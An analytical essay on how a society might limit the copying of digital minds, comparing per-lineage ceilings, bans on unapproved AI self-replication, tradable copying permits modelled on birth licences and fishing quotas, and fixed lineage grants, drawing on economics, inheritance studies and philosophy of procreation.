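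Three large Kentucky stud farms, Spendthrift, Ashford and Three Chimneys, sued in 2021, arguing that the limit restrained competition and had no sound scientific basis. In February 2022 Kentucky legislators introduced a bill to forbid such limits, and the Jockey Club withdrew the rule the same month. The oldest horses the rule covered were then two years old, so it never restricted any stallion.

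Nobody can therefore say whether the limit would have protected the breed. The episode is better evidence about the politics of such limits. The cost of the ceiling fell on a few owners who knew what they stood to lose, while the benefit was spread across all future Thoroughbred breeders. The owners opposed the ceiling even though it exempted every stallion already at stud. A government would be harder to pressure than a private registry, but a lineage that already holds 57% of the votes would also be a stronger opponent than three stud farms.

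The rule was also weaker than a per-lineage ceiling. It limited each stallion to 140 matings a year, but each of his sons would have had the same allowance. A successful male line could therefore have kept growing through its sons, just as a lineage of digital minds could if every copy had its own yearly allowance.

### Bans on unapproved replication

Some people who worry about losing control of AI want to forbid it from copying itself without permission, which amounts to a ceiling of zero with exceptions for authorised copies. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, is an appeal for governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of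 2026. Its text leaves the choice of limits to them, but its supporting material gives unauthorised self-replication as one example.

A ban of this kind restricts who can decide to make a copy but does not limit how many copies are made. Humans could approve a million copies of one system. The thousands of agents that OpenAI ran on one mathematics problem would have been allowed, because OpenAI chose to run them. The ceiling's main claim to fairness is that it gives every original the same allowance, whereas under a ban, whoever grants approvals can favour some lineages over others. If a digital mind had moral status, the ban would also let members of another group decide whether it could ever reproduce.

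Published accounts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, give no grounds for calling it a ban on replication. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits. Reason names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Self-replication is not among these five, and the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,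 does not mention it.

The bill sets a ceiling of zero for one class of system, since nobody could lawfully possess an instance. These provisions do not limit the number of copies of other systems. Sanders and Casar also want a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If such a system had moral status, enforcing the ceiling would mean killing it, a problem the summary does not address.

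Another American bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* from the Office of Rep. Sherman, does cover self-replication. It describes a programme of grants and research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of monitoring AI systems for this and several other traits, including self-awareness and ambition, and of preventing them. This research could help someone enforce a ceiling later, but the programme would not set one.

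### A ceiling drafted by language models

A more detailed limit on copying comes from an experiment in which language models wrote constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 drafting sessions with six families of models. In each session, one model played every part, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions added an authoritarian. The characters proposed articles separately, reacted to one another's proposals and made final arguments. A neutral secretary then drafted the constitution, and the others voted on every point. The 40 constitutions contained 627 clauses.

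To find the most unusual clauses, Ricaud and Galushko turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then measured its distance from the most similar passages in two collections of human law, one with 187 national constitutions and three human-rights documents, the other with five laws and declarations on AI and digital rights. Only one clause, on self-replication, fell in the most extreme range for both collections. It lets an agent spend at most 2% of its computing power in any 24-hour cycle on replicating itself. Any replication beyond "routine maintenance" also needs prior approval from at least 70% of the agents designated as "resource-stewards".

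This tells us little about whether AI agents would want such a limit, because the instructions asked for red lines, so the models had to forbid something, and they had nothing at stake. The clause's extreme score also doesn't make it wise. Ricaud and Galushko warn that the measure responds to vocabulary as well as ideas, and few constitutions discuss computing power per 24-hour cycle. The score does fit the view that human law has no ready model for rationing copies. The nearest equivalent they could suggest was a quota on a permitted activity, with a licence needed to exceed it.

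Other clauses show why an AI nation might need a limit. A guaranteed minimum of computing power was among the most common subjects, and constitutions from 38 of the 40 sessions had clauses on ending an agent's existence, many of them to prevent arbitrary termination. A nation that guaranteed computing power, protected agents from termination and allowed free copying would face the bankrupt welfare system that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, and it could not easily delete the extra copies. Ricaud and Galushko also found that no clause addressed whether consent that an agent gives before it is split still binds the agents that exist afterwards. A nation whose ceiling depends on the original's agreement would have to settle this.

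The 2% limit would restrict copying less than it appears to. Copying software takes very little computation, so 2% of a day's supply might be enough for many copies. Even if one copy took a full day's supply, a lineage that pooled its allowances would have its first copy after 50 days. Each new member would add another 2% to the daily pool, so the lineage would have roughly 800 members after a year.

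Most of the restraint would therefore have to come from the stewards. Suppose every copy in the three-lineage example were a steward and each lineage voted as a block. With 57% of the votes, A could not approve its own copying alone, but it could with C's support, which would bring the total to 71%. A alone could also veto any other lineage's copying, while B and C could stop A only by voting together.

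## Copying permits that can be bought and sold

Under a ceiling of 50 copies per original, C has 20 places it doesn't want, and A would pay up to 69 credits a year for one of them. Tradable copying permits let A buy from C. The authorities distribute a fixed number of permits among the lineages, which then trade them until they belong to whoever will pay most.

*An Old Solution to a Growing Problem?* (Abegão, 2020) notes that economists developed the idea of tradable permits for human births and that nobody has ever put it into practice. The practical evidence on tradable permits comes from pollution and fishing.

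### Licences to have children

The economist Kenneth Boulding first proposed tradable permits for having children in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Every girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population steady. The unit would be the "deci-child", and ten units would entitle a woman to one legal birth. A woman who wanted two children would have two units to spare, while one who wanted three would have to buy, inherit or be given eight more. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) reprints the passage, in which Boulding expects rich people and those who are fond of children to buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts". He also considers giving eleven or twelve units to every child of either sex, so that couples could pool them.

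Such a certificate keeps a human population steady because parents die, but digital minds might not. If every new copy received a licence to make one more and took an hour to use it, an original would have 24 copies after a day and 8,760 after a year. Permits for digital minds therefore have to limit how many instances exist at once, rather than how many copies each new instance may make.

David Heer pointed out a related gap in Boulding's scheme for humans in 1975. The licences control births, but deaths and migration also change the size of a population, and some people would have children without a licence. Heer would keep Boulding's units but let the government buy them on the market, for example to offset each unlicensed baby. The government would also pay interest to people under 35 who lent it their units, to encourage them to have children later. Nobody under 18 could receive or buy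 units, and a woman whose child died before turning 18 would get enough units to have another.

In *The Economics of the Steady State*, Daly (1974) made Boulding's licences part of a plan for an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of goods. The government would also auction quotas for extracting natural resources and set limits on incomes and wealth. Daly thought free exchange required low inequality and weak monopolies, so those limits became more urgent as markets spread to vital areas of life. In a later version of the plan, people received licences at birth and could bequeath them. If a girl died before having children, her parents could use her licence or sell it.

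In *Allocation, distribution, and scale*, Daly (1992) argues that tradable permits require a government to separate three goals. Scale is the total number of permits, distribution is who owns them at the start, and allocation is who ends up using them. The government settles the first two and leaves the third to the market. A per-lineage ceiling, by contrast, uses a single number for all three.

Abegão describes a more recent proposal by Theodore Lianos (2018) that gives each couple three shares, each worth half a child, and lets couples trade them worldwide. A Portuguese couple who wanted two children could buy their fourth share from a couple in the United States.

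### Cheap licences and expensive ones

An obvious worry is that the rich would buy up the licences of the poor. De la Croix and Gosseries model this with two groups of parents, unskilled and skilled, who earn different wages. Each parent chooses consumption c, a number of children n, and an amount e to spend on each child's education, so as to maximise

ln c + γ ln(n × π(e))

Here γ is the weight the parent gives to children, and π(e) is the chance that a child becomes skilled, which rises with e. Raising a child also takes a fraction φ of the parent's time. Unskilled parents give up less income for that time because their wage w is lower, so they have more children and spend less on educating each one.

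Suppose the government gives each parent L licences, which they can trade at a price p. The parent's budget is then, in outline,

c = w(1 − φn) − ne − p(n − L)

The last term is a cost for parents who have more than L children and an income for those who have fewer.

De la Croix and Gosseries separate three effects of such a scheme on redistribution. The most important for copying is the tradability effect, whose direction depends on the price of a licence. A cheap licence adds little to the cost of a child, so unskilled parents still have more children than their allowance covers and must buy licences from skilled parents. Money then flows from poor to rich. An expensive licence takes a much larger share of a low income than of a high one, so unskilled parents have fewer children and sell their spare licences, and money flows from rich to poor. If both groups pay for some education, the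 direction of the flow in this model switches at a price of θ/(1 − φL), where θ is the amount of schooling that every child gets free.

De la Croix and Gosseries (2009) keep this result in the published version. They also consider countries that want more births. These countries could issue tradable exemptions from having children. Poor families, who have more children, would need fewer exemptions and could sell the rest.

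"Benefit the poor" refers only to money. When licences are expensive, poor parents have more income but fewer children, and some of them may have wanted the children more than the income.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a clan of uploads that copies itself to become numerous and then lives on welfare. The clan resembles the poor parents in this model, so it would buy permits while they were cheap and might sell them once they became expensive. Lineage A is the richest and has the most to gain from copies, so with equal allowances it buys permits whether they are cheap or expensive.

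Boulding and Daly expected trade to make incomes more equal, because rich families would spend their money on children. This reasoning doesn't apply to copies that earn enough to cover their costs. A pays 20 credits for a permit only when the copy will bring in at least 20 after running costs, so having more copies doesn't make A poorer.

### Sharing out 150 permits

Suppose the authorities issue 150 permits, each valid for a year. At a price of p credits, A wants 120 − p permits, B wants 60 − p and C wants 30 − p. Total demand is 210 − 3p, which equals 150 when p is 20. A then holds 100 permits, B 40 and C 10, the same as under the flat tax of 20 credits.

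As long as each lineage simply buys and sells at the going price, the way the authorities first distribute the permits affects only who pays, and the lineages end up with these numbers regardless.

| Initial distribution | A | B | C | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | pays 2,000 | pays 800 | pays 200 | receives 3,000 |
| 50 free permits each | pays 1,000 | receives 200 | receives 800 | nothing |
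| Free permits in proportion to present size (86, 43 and 21) | pays 280 | receives 60 | receives 220 | nothing |

An auction suits a government that wants to compensate people harmed by copies, because it raises as much money as the tax. Giving each lineage the same number of free permits instead compensates the other lineages, including any that never wanted many copies.

The third method, which economists call grandfathering, is the easiest to get the largest lineage to accept. It also rewards past copying, including copying done in anticipation of the plan. If A heard about the plan in time, it could double to 240 copies just before the count, which would entitle it to 109 of the 150 permits. It could then delete the extra copies and sell nine permits.

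De la Croix and Gosseries favour grandfathering in one case, a world market in which countries receive procreation rights in proportion to their existing fertility. Poorer countries usually have higher fertility, so this redistributes more money to them than equal rights would. Among the three lineages, the richest also has the most copies, so the same rule favours the rich.

Trade makes every lineage richer than it would be under a ceiling of 50. Counting the value of its copies and what it pays or receives for permits, A gains 1,225 credits a year, B gains 55 and C gains 610. Trade also fills the 20 places that C left empty, and those extra copies do 400 credits of harm to everyone else, at a flat 20 credits per copy. After subtracting that harm, the population is still 1,490 credits better off.

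But A's share of all instances rises from 38% under the ceiling to 67%, and C's falls from 23% to 7%. If every instance has a vote, C has sold most of its votes along with its permits. The 800 credits are real compensation, but A can now outvote the other two and change the rules, including the rule that gave C its free permits.

### When trading suits the purpose

Trading is common in environmental law and rare elsewhere, apart from a few cases such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Weisbach, in *Regulatory Trading* (2023), tries to explain the difference. His first example is two factories, High and Low, that each emit 100 units of carbon dioxide. The government wants to halve the total, but it doesn't know that cutting emissions costs High more than Low. If it limits each factory to 50 units and lets them trade, Low might cut its emissions to 25 units and sell 25 permits to High,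 which emits 75. Total emissions are still 100 units, and the factories have found the cheapest way to reach that total.

Weisbach thinks trading works well under five conditions:

- The thing traded is well mixed, so that it does the same harm whoever is responsible for it.
- The authorities can measure it.
- The cost of giving it up varies widely.
- The market is deep, with plenty of trade.
- There are few moral objections or market failures.

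Carbon dioxide does well on all five. When a pollutant isn't well mixed, trading can produce a "hot spot", where so many permits end up in one place that people nearby are harmed. American law doesn't allow trading in hazardous air pollutants, and Weisbach points out that such trading would probably create hot spots.

Copies meet the first condition for only some harms. An instance uses the same amount of electricity and takes the same share of a basic income whichever lineage it belongs to. But its effect on elections, and on the risk that one fault stops a large part of the economy, depends on how many other instances are in its lineage. If trading leaves one lineage with two-thirds of all instances, it creates a hot spot for both of these harms.

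Weisbach also warns that trading can defeat the purpose of a regulation. This seems right if the authorities restrict copying to stop A from ruling the others, because A could buy the others' permits. That objection to the sale doesn't apply if they restrict copying because hardware is scarce.

The third condition holds easily in the example, because extra copies are worth far more to A than to C. The fourth fails because the market has only three traders, and only one of them is a buyer. The European Union's carbon market, by comparison, covers about 11,000 sources of emissions. If each lineage starts with 50 permits, A does best by buying about 38 and hiding that it wants more. The price then falls to 14, A is 162 credits a year better off than if it had bought 50 at 20, and C's income from sales drops from 800 to 476. A real population might contain thousands of lineages, but a few large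 ones could still hold down the price.

As for the moral condition, Weisbach leaves aside markets in highly personal things such as babies and organs, and rights to reproduce are arguably in the same category.

### Capping what one lineage may hold

The simplest way to prevent a hot spot is a holding cap, which limits how many permits one lineage may hold. Suppose each lineage again starts with 50 free permits and can buy more at the going price, but none may hold more than 80. A can buy only 30 more, which leaves 70 for B and C. B and C will use all 70 only if the price falls to 10, at which B runs 50 copies and C runs 20.

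C now sells 30 permits at 10 credits each instead of 40 at 20, so its income from sales falls from 800 credits to 300. It gets ten more copies, but these are worth only 145 credits, so C is 355 credits a year worse off. B, which no longer sells any permits, loses 55.

Lineage A gains from the cap even though the cap restrains it. It gives up 20 copies worth 590 credits, but its spending on permits falls by 700, from 1,000 to 300, so it gains 110 overall. The cap makes A buy fewer permits, which lowers the price, and A would have liked to do this on its own.

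| Holding cap | Copies of A, B and C | A's share | Price | C's income from sales | Yearly value of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 40, 10 | 67% | 20 | 800 | 8,775 |
| 80 | 80, 50, 20 | 53% | 10 | 300 | 8,475 |
| 74 | 74, 53, 23 | 49% | 7 | 189 | 8,268 |
| 60 | 60, 60, 30 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 7,575 |

With a cap of 80, A can still outvote B and C by 80 to 70. A cap of 75 would give A exactly half the votes, and 74 is the highest cap at which B and C together can outvote it. At 60, nobody needs to buy a permit, so the price is zero and the scheme is just a per-lineage ceiling. As the cap falls towards 60, the lineages become closer in size, and C has more copies but less money.

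This trade-off depends on C having permits to sell. If the authorities auctioned all 150 permits, C would benefit from the cap, because 200 credits would buy it 20 copies rather than ten. The public would lose instead, as auction revenue would fall from 3,000 credits to 1,500.

A government could also restrict sellers. Some regulators already require permit holders to use part of their allocation instead of selling it. Suppose every lineage must keep at least 20 of its 50 free permits. C now sells only 30, so permits are scarcer and the price rises to 25. C earns 750 credits from sales, almost as much as before, and has twice as many copies, so it ends up 95 credits better off. A pays more and runs 95 copies. C does much better under this rule than under the cap of 80, but the rule barely addresses domination, because A still has 63% of all instances.

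Weisbach discusses another remedy for hot spots, an exchange rate between permits. For copying, the law might require two permits for every copy after a lineage's 30th. A's demand for extra permits then raises the price to 24, and A runs 72 copies, B 30 and C only six. The total falls from 150 to 108, but A still has two-thirds of it. Of these remedies, only the cap directly limits A's size.

### Halibut and sablefish

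Fisheries have long used caps like this. *Fair Shares* (2026), from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, defines a catch share programme as one in which managers divide a fishery's total allowable catch into quotas and give each holder the exclusive right to catch a portion. Many programmes let holders sell their quota, and some limit how much any one of them may own. Kroetz and Sanchirico, in *Economic Insights into the Costs of Design Restrictions in ITQ Programs*, report that transferable quotas make overfishing much less likely and reduce the race to catch fish first. That is encouraging for using permits to control a total.

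Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries have one of the oldest American programmes of tradable fishing quotas. Its designers restricted trading partly because they feared that larger operators would buy out smaller ones, according to Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management*. One rule limits how much a single vessel may catch. For 2025, the federal agency in charge set the general limits at 0.5% of all halibut quota, or 70,250 pounds, and 1% of all sablefish quota, or 610,299 pounds (NOAA Fisheries, 2025).

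If the halibut limit applied everywhere, it would take at least 200 vessels to catch the whole quota. A limit this strict is possible only in a market with hundreds of participants. With three lineages, limiting each to less than a third of the permits would leave some permits unused.

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimated the cost of restrictions on trading by comparing restricted and unrestricted permits in the Alaskan programme. The restrictions reduced resource rent, roughly the value of the catch minus the costs of fishing, by an estimated 25% for halibut and 9% for sablefish. In the three-lineage example, a cap of 74 reduces the value of all copies by about 6%.

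The fishery estimates cover trading restrictions in general, so they don't isolate the cost of limiting size. They do show that pursuing social aims through a permit market can cost a lot, and that the cost can differ by a factor of almost three between two kinds of fish in the same programme. A government that capped the size of lineages would therefore have trouble predicting the cost.

Regulators also face pressure to relax caps that become inconvenient. NOAA removed the halibut vessel limits in four areas around the Aleutian Islands and the Bering Sea for 2023 through 2027. In the official notice, which appears in NOAA Fisheries' *Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska Federal Register Rules and Notices*, NOAA says that this gives participants more flexibility and stability while it considers a longer-term change. That may well be sensible for fishing in remote waters, but a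 temporary exemption for lineages could let A win an election and make the exemption permanent.

Trading quotas doesn't always concentrate a fishery among fewer participants. NOAA (2023) found that the number of participants holding annual allocations had grown in both of the Gulf of Mexico's quota programmes, and that the number of vessels catching red snapper had risen back towards its pre-quota level. But fishermen had obtained dealers' licences and dealers had opened accounts to hold quota, so the same people increasingly filled several roles, which NOAA warned could harm fairness. A rising number of permit holders is therefore weak evidence that control has spread, as would be a rising number of lineages on a register.

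### Leases, hoards and lapsed permits

At an interest rate of 10%, a lineage that wanted a copy for one year could lease a permit for 20 credits instead of buying a permanent one for about 200. But leasing could also let A get around the holding cap by using permits every year that C legally owns.

The cap therefore has to count the instances a lineage runs as well as the permits it owns. Alaska's vessel limits similarly apply to what a boat catches. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Halibut Sablefish IFQ Program Review* (2016) still needed separate sections on quota held by companies, on leasing and on hired masters (skippers who fish on a quota holder's behalf). Ownership records can also be limited. NOAA Fisheries classes quota holders as Alaskan or non-Alaskan by the business address they report, and does not try to check where they live.

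A lineage might also hoard permits, either to sell them later at a higher price or to keep other lineages small. In 1998, K. K. Fung proposed a scheme for human births that deals with hoarding by making birth coupons expire. As Abegão describes it, each coupon would last about 12 months, long enough to plan a pregnancy. A digital mind can use a permit in minutes, so an unused one could expire after a week without inconveniencing anyone.

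Making unused permits expire would stop speculators from hoarding them more reliably than it would stop A. Before a permit expired, A could use it to run another copy, even one with no work to do, and that copy might have a vote. A cap on how many permits anyone can hold, including unused ones, deals with this better.

A yearly copying permit is far more dangerous than a birth licence because it can expire while its instance is running, whereas nobody has to renew a birth licence to stay alive. If the three lineages already have 210 instances when the authorities issue 150 permits, 60 instances have no permit on the first day. C, which has 30 members and 50 permits, could sell 40 permits only by deleting or pausing 20 members. If digital minds have moral status, deleting them to sell their permits is killing them for money, and pausing them indefinitely may not be much better.

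The safest rule is to attach a permit to an instance for as long as that instance exists, and to let lineages trade only unused permits. Every existing instance would get a permit when the scheme began, and the authorities would reduce the total by retiring permits as instances ended. Even if nobody made new instances, with 2% ending each year, the population would still take about 17 years to fall from 210 to 150. After that, only about three permits a year would become available for new copies.

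Permits this scarce would be valuable, which would give lineages another reason to delete their members. Fung's scheme has the same problem, because it issues birth coupons when somebody dies and lets the relatives inherit them. He regarded a voluntary early death by a hopelessly ill person as a gift to the next generation, but conceded that relatives might pressure the sick, and even the healthy elderly, to die early.

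To remove the incentive, the authorities could take back the permit whenever an instance ends. A lineage that lost a member in an accident would then have to buy a new permit to replace it. Heer's rule for mothers who lose a child suggests an exception for accidents, but officials would have to tell accidents from deletions. A lineage that wanted to swap an old member for a newer edition would have a reason to disguise the deletion as an accident.

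## Grants, bonds and votes that do not grow with the lineage

Under a lineage endowment, the state pays a lineage the same amount however many copies it makes, so Lineage A receives the same payment for 120 copies as for 120,000. The endowment does not restrict copying, whereas taxes, ceilings and permits require anyone who wants to make a new copy to pay, stay under a limit or find someone selling a permit.

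The case for this approach depends on what is wrong with copying in the first place. A mind that copies itself, pays for the hardware and finds the copy a job hasn't obviously taken anything from anyone. The trouble starts when the copy arrives with its own claim on the common fund and its own vote, because other people then pay for a decision they had no part in. If extra copies bring no extra claims, that harm disappears. Officials don't have to put a price on it, and nobody has to delete or pause a mind to comply with the law. They don't even need to know how many members a lineage has, only which lineages exist. (Some people would go further and drop every other limit once copies stopped bringing claims.)

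### A basic income that pays for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom warn that copying can exhaust a universal basic income. How far the payment falls depends on the cost of running the cheapest mind.

Suppose an idle copy costs 15 credits a year and every mind receives a grant of 20. Each idle copy then makes a profit of 5 credits, so a lineage has no reason to stop copying. If the state instead fixes the whole fund at 1.5 million credits a year and divides it equally, 75,000 minds get 20 credits each. With many lineages drawing on the fund, copying stays profitable until there are 100,000 claimants. Each claimant, human or digital, then gets 15 credits, which is too little for a human to live on.

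Bostrom and Shulman conclude that with digital minds, a universal safety net needs rules on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. In their earlier paper, they think that preserving a basic income would require some mixture of restricting copying and favouring humans over digital minds with equal status and greater need. A lineage endowment does neither explicitly, but it pays some individuals much less than others.

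In the three-lineage example, a grant of 20 credits for each copy makes the nth copy worth 140 − n to A, 80 − n to B and 50 − n to C. A then makes 140 copies, B 80 and C 50, again not counting the originals. The grant raises the population from 210 to 270 and costs the public 5,400 credits a year, of which 1,200 goes to the 60 extra copies. Those copies earn less than they cost to run, losing a total of 630 credits a year before the grant.

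The state could instead use the same 5,400 credits to pay each lineage a fixed 1,800. No lineage gets more by making another copy, so the population stays at 210. If each lineage divides its grant equally, members receive 15 credits each in A, 30 in B and 60 in C.

The endowment removes a subsidy to copying but doesn't otherwise restrain it. If each copy also does 20 credits of harm in some other way, for instance by using scarce electricity, the right number of copies is still the 150 that a flat tax of 20 would produce. The endowment doesn't reduce A's dominance either. A has 57% of all copies with the endowment and 52% with the per-head grant, because a flat payment per copy encourages small lineages proportionally more.

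If a human baby gets a full grant of its own and a copy doesn't, a couple with two children draws four grants, while a digital mind and its two copies draw one between them. Bostrom and Shulman allow for different rules because digital minds are so much easier to copy. But that reason applies to the speed of copying, so a digital mind that made only two copies in thirty years could fairly ask why it is treated differently from the couple.

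### Who pays for a newcomer inside the lineage

The example so far treats each lineage as a single decision-maker. If members decide for themselves, the problem that the endowment solved between lineages recurs within each lineage.

Suppose n members share a grant E equally, and one of them makes a copy. Everyone's share falls from E/n to E/(n + 1), a loss of

E/n − E/(n + 1) = E/(n(n + 1)).

Together the n existing members lose n times this amount, or E/(n + 1), which equals the newcomer's share. The copier bears only 1/n of the loss. In A, where 120 members have 15 credits each, the newcomer gets 14.88 credits. The copier loses about 0.12 of a credit, and its relatives lose the rest.

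This matters if the copier benefits from the newcomer's share, either because it cares about its copy or because it made the copy agree to hand the money over, much as Hanson's copies agree to start life in debt. Suppose a different member makes each copy and counts the copy's earnings and grant share as gains. A member of A will then make the nth copy as long as 120 − n, plus the newcomer's share, is more than its own small loss. A grows to 133 copies, B to 81 and C to 59.

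| | No grant | 20 credits per copy | 1,800 per lineage, lineage decides | 1,800 per lineage, members decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of A, B and C | 120, 60, 30 | 140, 80, 50 | 120, 60, 30 | 133, 81, 59 |
| Total copies | 210 | 270 | 210 | 273 |
| Yearly cost to the public, in credits | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Grant per head in A, B and C | none | 20, 20, 20 | 15, 30, 60 | 13.5, 22.2, 30.5 |

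The total of 273 is slightly higher than under the per-head grant, which the endowment was meant to improve on. The public is still better protected, because its bill stays at 5,400 however many copies there are. But the endowment removes the subsidy to copying only if the lineage can control its members.

A lineage could do this by requiring a vote before anyone copies, or by making the copier compensate its relatives. A simpler rule is to take the copy's share entirely from the copier's. A member of A with 15 credits who makes a copy might keep 7.50 and give the copy 7.50, so nobody else loses anything. A copier who counts the copy's share as its own loses nothing from the split, so it makes the copy only if the copy will earn enough to cover its own costs, and the lineages return to 120, 60 and 30. A copier who doesn't care about the copy's share loses 7.50 credits, which works like a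 small tax.

Inheritance law involves a similar choice between dividing money by head and dividing it by family branch. Suppose a woman leaves 120,000 euros to her six grandchildren, one from a daughter who has died and five from another who has also died. Dividing by head gives each grandchild 20,000 euros, while dividing by branch gives the only child 60,000 and the other five 12,000 each. Under division by branch, neither daughter could have increased her side's share by having more children.

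The drawback is inequality. A member of A whose line never copies again keeps 15 credits a year. In a line that copies ten times in succession, halving the share each time, the last copy gets about a hundredth of a credit. Dividing the grant equally among all members avoids this, but it lets the fastest copiers support their new copies partly from their relatives' shares.

### What French farmers did when the law divided their land

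Some evidence suggests that people have fewer children when those children must divide a fixed sum. Before the French Revolution, parents in some districts could leave almost everything to one heir, while in others the children divided the estate. In 1793 the revolutionary government abolished the right to choose a single heir and required equal division among all children, including daughters. The social scientist Frédéric Le Play later blamed these laws for France's unusually early fall in births.

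Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026), in *Revolutionary Transition*, tested Le Play's idea and found that the reforms reduced the number of children a woman had over her lifetime by 0.5. According to the working paper (Gay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2023), they first mapped 141 local customs and laws across 435 judicial districts to see where the reforms had changed the rules. They then compared women who could still have children in 1793 with women who were already too old, both in places where the rules changed and in places where they didn't. The places with no change show what would probably have happened without the reforms. As a further check, they compared women born near each other but on opposite sides of a border between two sets of rules.

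The working paper's estimate was higher, at about 0.7 children, or 24% of the 2.92 surviving children that women in the affected areas had averaged before. Either figure is large for a change in property law. The reform came as a surprise, so families probably had not adjusted beforehand. Only eight of 571 lists of grievances from 1789 mentioned inheritance.

A key reason for the fall was that farmers didn't want to break up their land. In the working paper's model, a household with L units of land and N workers produces

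(L − M)^(1 − α) × N^α

where M is the smallest plot that can produce anything and α measures how much labour matters compared with land. Take a farm of 40 units where M is 15. One heir has 25 productive units. Two heirs have 20 units each, of which only 5 are productive, and three heirs have about 13 each and grow nothing. If one heir inherits the whole farm and the siblings stay on to work it, a large family does no such damage.

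The French result is only partly encouraging for digital minds. Each estate went to one couple's own children, so other families lost nothing when that couple had another child. The study therefore supports paying a newcomer from its maker's share. It is weak evidence about a fund that 120 relatives hold in common, and no evidence about replacing a per-head grant with a fixed one, since French parents had no per-head grant to lose.

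Credits are also much easier to divide than farms. *Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Fontenay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2025) uses old borders between ethnic groups in 24 countries to compare inheritance customs. It finds that women in groups with a single heir have about one more child than women in groups that divide inheritances, and that the gap is larger where land is hard to divide. An earlier version (Fontenay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2024) put the gap at 0.85 children and found that it shrinks towards zero where farming depends mainly on labour.

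A digital mind with a job is more like the labour-intensive farmer, because it can make up for a small share with wages, so the prospect of a smaller grant might hardly affect its decisions. A mind that lives on the grant alone needs a share that at least covers its running cost. If each member costs 15 credits to run, 1,800 credits will support at most 120 idle members. Under a lineage endowment, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's clan of uploads could no longer bankrupt the welfare system, but it could still make so many copies that its members became destitute.

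### Who owes a newcomer its share

Whether a state may leave such a clan without support depends on an older dispute about whether parents or society should provide for a new person. *Parental justice* (2025) observes that the discussion usually starts from the presumption that people who choose to become parents are responsible for the cost. Eric Rakowski took this side in *Equal Justice* (1991), arguing that if resources were justly divided to begin with, other people's shares shouldn't shrink to pay for someone's choice to have a child.

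Steiner and Vallentyne's version, in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009), suits copies unusually well because they assume for simplicity that new people come into existence as adults. They hold that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. Suppose ten people share resources worth 90 units, so each may have 9. If twenty more people arrive through nobody's choice, the fair share falls to 3, and the first ten must give up or pay for anything above that.

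The result is different if somebody chose to make the newcomer. Suppose two people have 30 units of resources each, and one of them deliberately creates a third person. The maker can't then demand that all three have 20, just as someone who had used up 20 units couldn't demand an equal split of what was left. The other original person keeps 30. The newcomer has the same rights as anyone else and is also owed 30, which has to come from the maker, who is left with nothing.

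A per-head basic income treats every copy like one of the twenty who simply arrived. On Steiner and Vallentyne's view, this is a mistake, at least for the part of the income that comes from natural resources. Their argument doesn't quite support a lineage endowment either, because if maker and copy divided one share, each would have 15 units, half of the 30 the copy was owed at the start.

Their rule also requires everyone else to provide the newcomer's share if the maker can't. A maker with nothing left could therefore keep creating copies at other people's expense. The rule protects the others only if someone checks that the maker has the money before it makes each copy.

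Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, considers a case close to mass copying. He assumes that everyone has some duty to make people's prospects more equal. If makers owed nothing to others, he argues, someone could create millions of people by cloning, all with lives barely worth living, and equality would require everyone else to support them until all were poor. He concludes that makers must cover these "equality costs" themselves. Merely for having made the newcomer, they owe it much less, roughly a life worth living.

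This duty belongs to whoever voluntarily brought the newcomer into existence. Vallentyne says that a person cloned against their will has no special duty to the clone. Under a lineage endowment, if a thief copied a member of A a thousand times, the copies would belong to A's lineage and draw on A's 1,800 credits, although the thief ought to pay.

Not everyone accepts that makers should pay. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) suggests that each generation may have a collective duty to reproduce, so parents could be doing their part of a shared task even when an extra child leaves other people worse off. Everyone might then owe the parents some help. The argument is serious for human children, because humanity would die out without them. It is much weaker for copies of minds that don't age, though it might apply after a disaster that destroyed most of them.

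### Poverty that a copy did not choose

A member of A receives 15 credits a year and a member of C receives 60. The member of A may be just as deserving and need the money just as much. It is poorer because its ancestors made more copies, which seems like the kind of disadvantage a decent state should correct.

The view behind this objection is luck egalitarianism, which Thoma (2012) discusses in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*. Luck egalitarians think that people should be equally well off except where differences come from choices they can be held responsible for. Nobody chooses the family they are born into, so on this view a child has a right to the same prospects as everyone else, even if the parents are to blame.

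The objection is weaker for copies because a new copy remembers deciding to copy itself. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two instances of one AI could be more alike than a person and their distant past self. Instances might therefore share some rights and responsibilities. If so, a copy that gets half its maker's grant bears the result of a decision it remembers making.

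This reply works much better when the new copy's share comes from its maker alone. Each cut in a member's share then follows from a decision that it either made or remembers making. If the whole lineage draws on one fund, a member also gets poorer every time a distant cousin makes a copy. The reply doesn't work for copies that a company made without asking, or for instances that share a design but no memories.

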